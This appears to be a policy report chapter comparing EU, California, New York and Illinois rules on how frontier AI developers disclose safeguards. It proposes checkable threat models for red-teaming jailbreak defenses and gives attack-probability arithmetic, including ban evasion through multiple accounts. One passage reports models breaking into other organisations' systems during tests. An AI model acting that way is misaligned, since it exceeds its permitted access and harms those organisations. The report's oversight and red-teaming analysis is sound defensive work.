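FAR.AI could test four models without their developers' permission, but it couldn't make the developers explain which attackers their safeguards are meant to stop. Governments can demand such explanations. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to report on their models' catastrophic risks and how they manage those risks.

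None of these laws requires a company to publish a full threat model. The EU comes closest to asking for one, but in a report to a regulator. The EU column in the table mostly describes the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the law.

| Question | European Union | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer describe its safeguards? | All of them, with their limitations | Its general approach, and a summary of steps taken for each new model | Much as in California |
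| Must it report how it tested them? | All relevant results | A summary of risk assessments; safeguard tests not listed separately | Much as in California |
| Must it state its threat model? | Risk scenarios for misuse; types of attacker for theft | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities; no explicit duty to describe the attacker | Much as in California |
| Who receives the account? | The AI Office in full; the public in summary | The public | The public; in Illinois, also a redacted audit report |
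| What may it withhold? | From the AI Office, only what national security law requires | Trade secrets and details that affect security or public safety | Illinois allows redactions in the public audit report |
| Who checks? | The AI Office and outside evaluators | The attorney general; employees can report violations | New York: attorney general and a new state office. Illinois: independent auditors from 2028 |
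| What is the penalty? | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible recall | Up to $1 million per violation | New York: up to $1 million, then $3 million. Illinois: civil penalties |

### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU AI Act has extra rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable foundation models. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the providers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out in detail how to do this. Companies don't have to sign it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can show in other ways that they comply with the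 Act.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers severe risks and is reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report must describe every safeguard and its limitations, and explain why the safeguards are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have brought out the model's full ability.

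The developer must also give the AI Office all test results that help explain the risks, a description of how it ran and scored the tests, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The Office can use the samples to check whether a response scored as a refusal withheld the dangerous information. None of the four system cards from the summer of 2025 would have met these requirements on its own.

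The report must also describe each version of the model on the market and how the safeguards and risks differ between versions. On a natural reading, OpenAI would have to describe Astra's access tiers separately. The developer must state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold. Its assessment must include a safety margin, partly because people may get around the safeguards.

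The Code is less exact about attackers. For theft of the model, a developer must specify which threat actors its security is meant to stop. For misuse, it must write risk scenarios and report the results of modelling them. The measures on safeguards and Model Reports don't require it to state an attacker's skill, money or time, though a careful scenario would include them. A developer may also rate a risk simply as "moderate" or "critical", so it doesn't have to calculate expected damage as Clymer and colleagues propose.

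Companies don't need the AI Office's approval before a release. They normally have to deliver the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the Office can let a company that acts in good faith deliver it up to 15 business days late. That company must still send an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The interim report doesn't have to include the test results, so customers could use a model for three weeks before the Office sees how well the safeguards performed.

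After release, a developer must update the report if something seriously weakens its case that the risks are acceptable. A universal jailbreak that the developer couldn't fix would presumably require an update. The developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

### What the public and outside testers receive

The public gets much less information. Under the Code, companies publish summaries of their Model Reports only when necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards, but only at a high level, and companies can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

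Companies send the full reports to the AI Office through EU SEND, which the European Commission says keeps them confidential. The AI Act also restricts what officials can do with confidential information. A company could therefore tell the Office how many hours its red-teamers spent, how often they succeeded and which safeguards failed, while telling everyone else only that it had tested its filters and found the risk acceptable.

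The Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Comparing the two would help evaluators work out what the safeguards add. A developer is exempt if its model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process.

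The Code also deals with some of the obstacles that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. A company may not retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately endangering the public. It normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, although it can delay longer if publishing would increase the risk. These protections are stronger than those in many bug bounties, but companies set the criteria for choosing the evaluators, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak without being selected may not be protected.

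### The Commission's first requests

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had been sent requests.

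One set of requests concerned copyright and training data. The other covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, which is much of what a system card's reader would want to know. The Commission also asked providers of the most capable models about their duties under Article 55. The requests followed incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The Commission confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

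A request for information can lead to a formal investigation, and companies risk fines if they answer incorrectly or misleadingly. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. The Commission is building secure test environments for this purpose so that it doesn't have to rely only on what companies tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support the testing.

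The Office may not have enough people. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called for its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They wanted it to offer higher pay and hire faster, as the UK's AI Security Institute does. With too few specialists, the unit might miss a weak test even if the reports it receives are excellent.

The Commission can impose fines, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". It had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). No fine or recall under these rules appears to have followed by early December. The companies' answers go to the Commission, so they don't yet help anyone else judge the safeguards.

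### California's two public documents

California relies more on publication. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the important duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish two kinds of document, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

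The first is a framework that applies to all of a company's frontier models. The company must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and reviews whether they are adequate before it releases a model. It must also describe its approach to using third parties to assess how effective the safeguards are. But the law sets no minimum for any of these, such as a number of testers or hours of testing.

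*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that new laws increasingly rely on such frameworks to hold companies to account, and examines what the documents commit each company to do. This matters in California because the state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework. If a company promises 300 hours of red-teaming before each release, the attorney general can check whether it did the work, but a promise of "appropriate testing" leaves little to check.

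The second document is a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, and a system card can serve as one. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. The law doesn't list tests of safeguards separately. A developer could report them as part of its risk assessment, but it might also comply if it summarised only its capability tests and mentioned its safeguards briefly.

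The report also covers a model rather than each deployment configuration. Astra has the same underlying model with and without Daybreak Blue, so it is unclear whether a new access tier with fewer safeguards would count as a "substantially modified version". The EU's Code is better on this point because it explicitly calls for information on differences between versions.

### What California's definitions leave out

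California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. For cyberattacks, it covers only what a model does "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It therefore seems to exclude an attack in which a criminal jailbreaks a model and directs it, although many cyber safeguards are meant to prevent such attacks.

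The definition also excludes information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion resembles the idea of uplift, but is easier to apply to a single answer than to months of advice. A company might argue that each answer was already in a textbook, even though the help came from choosing the right answers and explaining why an experiment had failed.

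The law also doesn't count it as deployment when a company gives a third party access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. Anthropic's unfiltered platforms for contractors would probably fit this description, so opening them would not have required a transparency report. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. But the law doesn't specify whether "internal use" includes contractors, and the public can't obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

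### Redactions and false statements in California

Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted version for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. Anthropic's explanation of its 2025 redactions would probably have met this last requirement. However, the law doesn't require a company to send the unredacted version to anyone, so if a company redacts its threat model, no one outside might read it unless the state investigates.

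Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers smaller frontier developers too, but the section on civil penalties refers only to large ones.

Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and must first learn of a violation. Employees who assess or manage serious safety risks can report violations, and the law protects them from retaliation. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, a date that would give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The enacted law has no such requirement.

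The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the companies involved. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, it is 0.005%, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. A company could also lose customers over a public lawsuit, which adds to the deterrent.

### New York's new office

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it after negotiations that brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the changes cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version also dropped the outside audits included in earlier drafts.

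Like California, New York requires a transparency report with each new model and bans materially false or misleading statements. The main difference for safeguards may come from a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that the office can make rules under the Act. If that power extends far enough, the office could, without a new law, require companies to describe the attacker they tested against or to report results for each product.

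Under the Act, a company that only hosts or licenses somebody else's model is not a frontier developer (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A cloud company that offered another developer's model with weaker filters would therefore not have to publish its own report under the Act. Readers might have to rely on the original developer to describe that service in its report.

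### Illinois's audits

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require audits of frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, otherwise closely resembles the other two (DLA Piper, 2026). A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

Auditors must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts of interest. According to Greenberg Traurig, the auditors will evaluate whether the company substantially complies with the Act and assess its internal controls. The company must then publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted version of the audit report, and send both to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

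An audit of internal controls could catch problems that red-teaming can't. If an auditor had asked Anthropic in 2025 for a list of every platform where its classifiers were off, the company might have found its unfiltered contractor chats sooner. An auditor can also read the parts of a framework or test report that the public version leaves out.

But an audit of compliance is different from a test of safeguards. Wilson Sonsini describes the audit as covering the Act's requirements for frameworks. Suppose a framework promises that experts will try to jailbreak each new model, and the company hires two experts for an afternoon. The auditor could confirm that the company kept its promise, although an afternoon is far too short to test safeguards against an attacker who has weeks. The audits' value will depend on whether auditors also judge the adequacy of a company's measures, and on how much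 of that judgement is left after redaction.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The most direct official advice on threat models in the US comes from non-binding drafts by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST published drafts of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) in July 2024 and January 2025. They advise developers to draw up threat profiles, which set out who might misuse a model and for what harmful task. They also recommend that developers disclose how they assess and manage the risk of misuse.

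After comments on the first draft, NIST added more material on open models and on how much risk a model adds beyond what attackers can already do, and expanded its advice on chemical, biological and cyber risks. A threat profile is closer to what a red team needs than anything the three state laws explicitly require.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary and legally unenforceable accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

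### "We use filters against weapons-related abuse"

Suppose a large developer describes its safeguards against weapons in one sentence: "We use filters against weapons-related abuse." The sentence doesn't specify an attacker, product or test result. The answers here on whether it would satisfy each law are interpretations of the texts, not rulings by a regulator or court.

**European Union.** The sentence would clearly fail in a Model Report to the AI Office, where the developer would have to describe each filter, its limitations and its resistance to jailbreaks, and supply the relevant test results. It might be enough for the safeguards part of the public summary, because the Code requires only a high-level description there. The developer would still have to summarise the results of its risk assessment.

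**California.** The sentence would probably be enough to describe the safeguard itself, as long as the framework and transparency report properly covered the other required topics. These include how the company reviews whether its safeguards are adequate, which the sentence doesn't address. A company that published nothing else would therefore violate the law, but a few more general paragraphs might be enough to comply.

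The ban on misleading statements could matter more. A company whose filters covered only biological weapons, as Anthropic's new classifiers did at the launch of Claude Opus 4, could give readers a false impression if it published only the sentence about "weapons-related abuse". A company that published the same sentence but switched its filters off for thousands of users could also mislead them. The attorney general would have to show that the omission was material, and the company could argue that it had acted reasonably and in good faith. A claim such as "Our filters check every request about any kind of weapon" would be much easier to prove false.

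In New York, the answer is probably the same as in California, at least until the new office makes rules. The office could require a safeguard's description to include the products the safeguard covers, and then the sentence would no longer be enough.

In Illinois, a statement that the developer uses filters might be enough in the published documents, but from 2028 an auditor could ask for evidence that the filters exist and find out where they are switched off. But if the framework promised only to "use filters", an auditor who found them running might have no violation to report, even if a published jailbreak could bypass them in ten minutes.

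## What a published threat model should specify

The statement "We use filters against weapons-related abuse" may satisfy a law, but no red team can prove it false as long as the company runs any filter. Carlini and colleagues give an example of a claim that is easier to test, in which the designer of an image classifier writes that it should withstand changes to a picture of up to 1.5 in $L_2$ distance (the square root of the summed squares of the changes to all the pixels). Fooling the classifier with a change of 1.4 refutes this claim, but needing a change of 2 does not, because the designer never promised to stop changes that large.

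A single distance isn't enough to describe an attack on a chatbot, so the developer's threat model has to specify more. The table covers ten items, using the example of an invented company that wants to prevent ransomware attacks on hospitals. The rows on harm and exclusions each include a factual claim that could turn out to be false, because a statement of aims alone can't be.

| Item | Vague | Checkable | Finding that would prove it false |
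|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | "We take cyber risks seriously." | "We want to prevent ransomware attacks that stop a hospital from treating patients. All 80 test requests come from the steps of such an attack." | Thirty of the requests are about sending spam. |
| Attacker's skill, money and numbers | "We protect against low-resource actors." | "We expect at most 50 attackers a year, working alone, with no security training and less than $5,000." | The company banned 200 such people in six months. |
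| Access route and account | "We apply appropriate safeguards across our products." | "The same filters check every request from free and paid accounts, in the chat product and the API." | Paid API accounts can switch a filter off. |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | "We tested against sophisticated attacks." | "Testers could read the rules that our filters apply, but not the filters' code." | A tester reports that the company withheld the rules. |
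| Attempts and time | "We tested extensively." | "Ten testers spent 60 hours each, with no limit on requests." | Time sheets show an average of 15 hours. |
| Outputs to block | "We block harmful content." | "The filters block working ransomware code but allow explanations of how ransomware works." | A plain request gets working code. |
| Version and configuration | "The model passed our safety tests." | "Testers attacked version 4.2 with the filters that customers now face." | The company replaced a filter after the tests. |
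| Success | "We found no serious jailbreaks." | "No attack got usable answers to 40 or more of the 80 requests." | One attack got 45. |
| Exclusions | "No safeguard is perfect." | "We do not claim to stop states or anyone who steals the model. Only our staff and 40 vetted security companies can use it without filters." | Contractors can too. |
| Review | "We monitor risks continually." | "We will publish new results by 1 September, or within 14 days of learning of a universal jailbreak." | No new results appear by 2 September. |

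### Where the items come from

Most of the ten items appear in published proposals, but no proposal includes them all. The second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute, comes closest. Its threat profiles cover the attacker, the harm, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, and how the model could help with each task. A criminal group and a state might make different use of a model's ability to find software flaws, so each would need its own profile. The draft also advises developers to consider how many attackers there may be.

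The draft's advice on red-teaming covers access, knowledge and time separately. Developers should record the testers' expertise, resources, level of access and time, and compare the testers with a real attacker. They should also consider each level of access, from a limited API to the model's own code and parameters, and find the lowest at which the red team succeeds. None of the proposals would have developers specify the type of user account. Adding it is this report's inference from products such as GPT-6 Astra, which gives approved defenders help that it refuses to ordinary customers.

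*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* distinguishes up to four levels of attacker knowledge: full knowledge of the system, partial knowledge ("gray-box"), no knowledge, and neither knowledge nor direct access ("no-box"). Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who don't know that a defence exists, and call defending against them "an absolute bare-minimum". The U.S. AI Safety Institute adds that developers should state what they didn't tell their testers.

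A published threat model should define the outputs to block, which a company can do using the AI Security Institute's method of turning usage rules into requirements. We infer that it should also specify whether these outputs are text, code, images or actions, because models have done well in chat and worse with tools. Finally, it should state the product's version and configuration, which STREAM and GovAI treat as part of a test report. Otherwise, a company can make a claim about one product and support it with tests of another.

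A threat model should define success because different tests can use the word differently. In robotics, *Physical AI* warns against comparing attacks that merely make a task go badly with attacks that trigger behaviour the attacker chose in advance. For chatbots, Clymer and colleagues describe three ways to score a red team. In the most realistic, testers don't know the right answers and are penalised heavily for submitting a wrong one, much as a novice would lose time by following bad advice. In an intermediate version, testers see their scores and aren't penalised for mistakes. In the easiest, testers know the answers in advance and only have to get the model to produce them. The same safeguards would look strongest in the most realistic test, so "40 of 80 requests" means little unless the company explains how it ran the test.

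A published threat model should list the threats it excludes because, under Carlini and colleagues' rule, an attack outside the threat model doesn't break the defence. That rule is fair only if the company publishes its exclusions before anyone attacks, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it excluded threats that need little help from the model. The threat model should also list everyone who can avoid the filters. This second requirement is an inference from Anthropic's later discovery that its contractors could avoid them.

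Both institutes also recommend a plan for keeping the assessment up to date. In its 2025 report, Anthropic set an annual deadline and promised to reassess before putting an existing model into a new kind of product or offering a form of access, such as fine-tuning, that might make safeguards harder to enforce. It also said that if its output classifiers went down and harmful answers got through, it would treat this as somewhat worse than having a universal jailbreak available. We infer that a threat model should also give a date for the next results, which is the promise outsiders can check most easily.

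### Attack ratings for hardware

Computer security has a more standardised way to describe an attacker's effort. Evaluators who certify products under the Common Criteria, an international security standard, rate attacks on several factors. EURO MILS's *Addendum to CEM*, a supplement to the standard's evaluation method, lists five: elapsed time, the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment.

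ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), guidance for the EU's certification scheme, assigns points to attacks on devices such as smart meters, based on factors including time and expertise. Finding an attack scores 1 point for time if it takes between one and eight hours, 2 points for up to 40 hours, and 5 points for more than 180. An expert adds 2 points and a layman adds none. A company that writes a threat model for its own chatbot chooses the figures itself, but under the EU scheme the evaluators must justify their ratings, the developer can challenge them, and a certification body settles any disagreement.

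All of the five factors except equipment have a clear place among the ten items. Equipment should go with the attacker's skill and money, because software such as Anthropic's automated red-teaming system can replace both. ENISA counts unattended time at one third, since a computer can work all day while a person works eight hours, so a 24-hour run of such a system counts as eight hours.

The guidance also scores finding an attack separately from repeating it, and assumes that a different person repeats it by following the finder's step-by-step instructions. An expert who finds a jailbreak in 33 hours, the shortest time in Anthropic's public challenge, would score 2 points for time and 2 for expertise. A novice who copies the published jailbreak in under an hour would score zero on both.

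ENISA adds the two scores because a complete attack needs both stages. For chatbots, that total could be misleading, since thousands of people might copy a jailbreak that took one expert 33 hours to find. A threat model should therefore specify whether its attacker has to find a jailbreak or can copy one. This too is an inference, since ENISA's scheme covers hardware.

### Why the number of attempts matters

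If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^k$, or about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. The chance is the same if the attempts are split among attackers, so with ten attackers making ten attempts each, there is also a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. To keep the chance to 5% over 300 attempts, a safeguard could fail only about once in 5,850 attempts.

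However, real attempts affect one another. The table, which uses invented assumptions, starts from the same 1% and changes only what happens after a refusal.

| After each refusal | Chance of success within 10 attempts | Within 100 | Within 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| The attacker learns, and the next attempt is 0.1 percentage points more likely to succeed | 14% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
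| The company has a 5% chance of detecting and permanently banning the attacker | 8% | 17% | 17% |
| The attacker repeats the same attack, which has a 1% chance of always working and otherwise never works | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Bans break the independence assumption because an attacker can make the hundredth attempt only after getting through 99 refusals without a ban. At 5% per refusal, fewer than 1% of attackers would last that long. However many attempts the attacker plans, the chance of succeeding before a ban can't exceed

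$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 17\%.$$

That limit applies to one account. An attacker who can open ten, and whom the company doesn't recognise, has an 84% chance of success with at least one of them. If the attacker also learns from each ban, the chance is higher. The proposals cover how much time the attacker has, but the calculation suggests that a threat model should also state the number of accounts and whether the company enforced bans during its tests.

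Developers can also fix the jailbreaks they detect. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case updates its models every 24 hours, so a jailbreak may stop working after a day. Before the update, a red-teamer could use the jailbreak on every test request, whereas a real attacker might have use for only about three answers a day. To make the test more realistic, the developer updates the models during testing after a red-teamer has obtained three answers or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

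Clymer and colleagues assume in their risk model that attempts are independent, where an attempt is a whole project lasting more than two weeks. This assumption is more plausible than treating one person's prompts as independent, but it would still fail if one attacker published a jailbreak that the others could use.

### A complete example

The following threat model is for an invented developer, Harrow, which sells a chat product and an API and offers trusted access to some laboratories.

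> **Threat model for Harrow 2, 1 March 2027**
>
> We want to stop people from using Harrow 2 to make or spread a pathogen on the government's control list. We expect at most 20 attackers a year. Each works alone, has no biology degree and can use $20,000, three accounts and 100 hours. They can use published jailbreaks and attack software, and they know our filters' rules but not their code. In the chat product and the API, filters block instructions for making, altering or spreading a listed pathogen in text, code or images. Sixty vetted laboratories have trusted access, which allows help with altering pathogens for research. Nobody else outside the company can avoid the filters. In February, twelve professional testers each spent 100 hours attacking version 2.3, now on sale, through ordinary accounts with bans switched on. An attack succeeds if it gets usable answers to at least 30 of 50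 secret questions. No attack succeeded. The filters wrongly blocked 3% of 1,000 harmless biology questions. We do not claim to stop trained biologists, states, thieves who copy the model, misuse of trusted access, or harm that needs fewer than 30 answers. We will publish new results by 1 September, and within 14 days of a successful attack, a new product or a change to the filters.

The next table assumes that the outside tester has Harrow's permission to attack its products, and that the regulator can demand the company's records.

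| Claim | Public | Outside tester | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20 attackers a year | No | No | Partly, from records of bans |
| Filters cover the chat product and the API | No, because trying could break the usage rules | Yes, by sending the same requests to both | Yes, from settings and logs |
| Only 60 laboratories can avoid the filters | No | No | Yes, from account records |
| Twelve testers spent 100 hours each on version 2.3 | No | Only by taking part | Yes, from contracts and logs |
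| No attack got 30 usable answers | No | Not for February, but the tester can try new attacks | Yes, from transcripts |
| Filters wrongly block 3% of harmless questions | Roughly, by asking harmless questions | Yes, with a larger set | Yes, by repeating the test |
| New results by 1 September | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The public can fully check only the date. A regulator can check nearly everything about what Harrow has already done, but transcripts from February can't show whether somebody will find a new jailbreak in April. The regulator would need to run its own attacks or hire a tester to assess that.

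Harrow's threat model is complete, but its evidence is fairly weak. If each tester had a 22% chance of success, all twelve would still fail about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a rate that high. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 20 equally skilled attackers would succeed is over 99%. Harrow's attackers are supposed to be less skilled than its testers, so their chances should be lower, but the test doesn't measure how much lower. To rule out a success rate of 5% with the same confidence, Harrow would need 59 testers to all fail.

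## Why threat models are left vague

Harrow's threat model fits in one paragraph, but none of the real companies discussed so far has published one as complete. Companies have given several reasons for withholding detail, and other reasons are easy to infer. Most of these reasons justify withholding some detail, but usually less than companies withhold.

### Help for attackers and competitors

The best reason for secrecy is that detail can help an attacker. Anthropic removed "information that could enable threat actors" from its 2025 report, and Google said it withheld details of its attacker to prevent misuse. Someone who knew which routes to a weapon most worried a company would know which ones experts consider practical. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) adds that leaked details of safeguards could make jailbreaks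 more effective.

The argument for secrecy is strong for the steps of an attack, the test questions and working jailbreaks, but weak for the attacker's budget or the hours that red-teamers worked. A terrorist who reads that a company tested its filters against people with $20,000 learns nothing about how to get past them. Anthropic described its attackers' scientific background and the length of their project while keeping its priority threats secret. It also announced that its new measures were not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks.

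Exclusions are a harder case, because they can show attackers what a company has left unguarded. When Anthropic disclosed that its new classifiers covered only biological weapons, readers could infer that chemical weapons had less protection. But an attacker could have learned that by sending a few requests, just as FAR.AI found that two companies' APIs blocked no plain requests about cyberattacks. A company reveals little by publishing a gap that is so easy to find, but it would reveal more by naming an obscure pathogen that its filters miss, because most attackers wouldn't have thought of it.

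Companies also want to keep secrets from competitors. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave "no further details" about the model's architecture, hardware or training (quoted by Stanford CRFM), citing "the competitive landscape" (noted by Bucknall and colleagues). A similar argument applies to safeguards, because strong ones let a company release a model it would otherwise hold back, and a rival could benefit from knowing how they work.

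Commercial cost is a reason to keep a classifier's training data and design private. It doesn't explain why a company would hide its test results, since OpenAI published its monitor's recall and precision in 2025 and evidently found the cost acceptable. Software companies have long objected to openness about security for the same reason. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) reply in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that security practice became more open anyway, and that this doesn't appear to have crippled the industry.

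### Kerckhoffs's principle

Carlini and colleagues assume that attackers know the defence, following Kerckhoffs's principle, which comes from military ciphers. Kerckhoffs argued that a system should be able to fall into enemy hands "without causing trouble". The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used." A key makes a better secret than a design because fewer people know it and it is easier to replace after a leak.

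Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a good design can make an attacker's work harder. They object to relying on secrecy, because the owner may then overestimate how safe the system is, and outsiders have less chance to find and report flaws. They also don't think the principle obliges anyone to publish every detail.

Kerckhoffs's principle applies only partly to classifiers, because a classifier has no key. An attacker who tried a billion keys a second would need about $10^{22}$ years to try all $2^{128}$ possible keys of a cipher with a 128-bit key. With a good cipher, a wrong guess gives no hint about the right key, but each time a classifier blocks or passes a request, the attacker learns a little about what it blocks and can adjust the next attempt.

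Keeping the classifier secret gives some protection, because anyone with a copy could test jailbreaks on their own computer, where the company can't see the attempts or ban the account. But secrecy only delays an attacker who can keep querying the product. Retraining the classifier is the nearest equivalent to changing a cryptographic key, and Anthropic said it could do this in under an hour. Unlike a new key, though, a retrained classifier probably shares many weaknesses with the old one.

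Once people know which metric a developer uses, they can aim for a good score instead of a good system, which makes the metric less useful. Hall and colleagues also point out this problem, and know of no close equivalent in security. It is a good reason to keep the questions used to test safeguards secret.

None of this justifies hiding the threat model, which security engineers generally treat as part of a system's specification. Hall and colleagues want the threat model to be complete enough that anyone who thinks of a new threat can look up whether the designers meant to stop it.

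### Claims that could prove false

A company's lawyers would have good reason to prefer "we test extensively" to "no attack succeeded in 1,200 hours", because the more specific claim may turn out to be wrong. In California, the company could face a penalty for a materially false statement or for breaking its own published framework. Developers don't seem to have given this reason publicly, but the wording of some commitments is consistent with it. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2026, it described the goals in its new safety roadmaps as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

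The legal risk depends on the kind of claim. An accurate record of a past test, such as the number of testers and their hours, carries little risk. Promises about the future and claims about every user are riskier. If Anthropic had written in May 2025 that only vetted customers could avoid its classifiers, the contractor chats would have made that claim false for almost a year. A company can reduce the risk by dating its claims and separating measurements from assumptions and promises, but eliminating the risk would make the claims untestable.

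Cryptographers accept this risk partly because stated assumptions make failures easier to handle. Hall and colleagues give the example of SIDH, a cryptographic method that researchers broke. The same attack worked on SIKE, a leading candidate for encryption that could resist quantum computers. Other researchers could then quickly discard ideas that relied on the same assumption. Similarly, if a study showed that attackers need only an afternoon of a model's help, readers would know to doubt any safety argument that relies on them needing weeks.

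A related reason threat models are left vague is Anthropic's argument that the risk "cannot be quantified" from real-world statistics. That is fair for the number of attacks and the damage they would do, but most of a threat model doesn't need those figures. A company can choose which attacker to test against without knowing how many such attackers exist. Harrow's only forecast about its attackers is how many to expect, and it could label that number as a guess.

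### Changing products and missing formats

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts audit the leading AI companies, and warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it could often fix a weakness in its classifiers in one to ten days. A report that takes a month to write may therefore describe safeguards that are no longer in use.

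But some parts of a threat model change more slowly. Even if a company replaces a filter, it is unlikely to make weekly changes to its list of harms or its assumptions about attackers' skills. For the parts that do change quickly, Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds, and expire automatically when they no longer do. They also recommend reviewing slow-changing parts periodically, checking again after major releases or incidents, and monitoring APIs automatically. A developer could start by putting a date and a version number on each result. Anthropic managed to correct Fable's system card when it changed a safeguard two days after the launch.

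Social media companies earlier lacked a common format for their transparency reports. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how they began publishing these reports after Google did so in 2010. Each company chose what to count and how, so readers couldn't easily compare the reports, and a company could leave out whatever made it look bad. The EU later required specific figures. X's report under the new rules listed over 2,000 content moderators whose primary language was English, but at most two each for Dutch and Polish.

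Readers can't compare threat models because there is no common format, but that doesn't explain why a company leaves out the budget it assumes an attacker has, which it could state in one sentence. The AI Security Institute has also offered a template since February 2025. Reporting takes time and money, and Bommasani and colleagues mention the worry that it takes resources away from reducing risks. Publishing a threat model should take little extra time or money, because a company has to settle most of the items in it before it can tell a red team what to do.

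### How much is choice

These reasons probably don't explain most of the silence, because similar companies disclose very different amounts. In the transparency index's category for model mitigations, Anthropic and OpenAI scored 80%, Google 40% and xAI zero. All four offer general-purpose chatbots and face much the same attackers, competitors and laws. The researchers compiled the reports on Anthropic and xAI themselves, so the gap between those two isn't due to one company agreeing to write a report and the other refusing.

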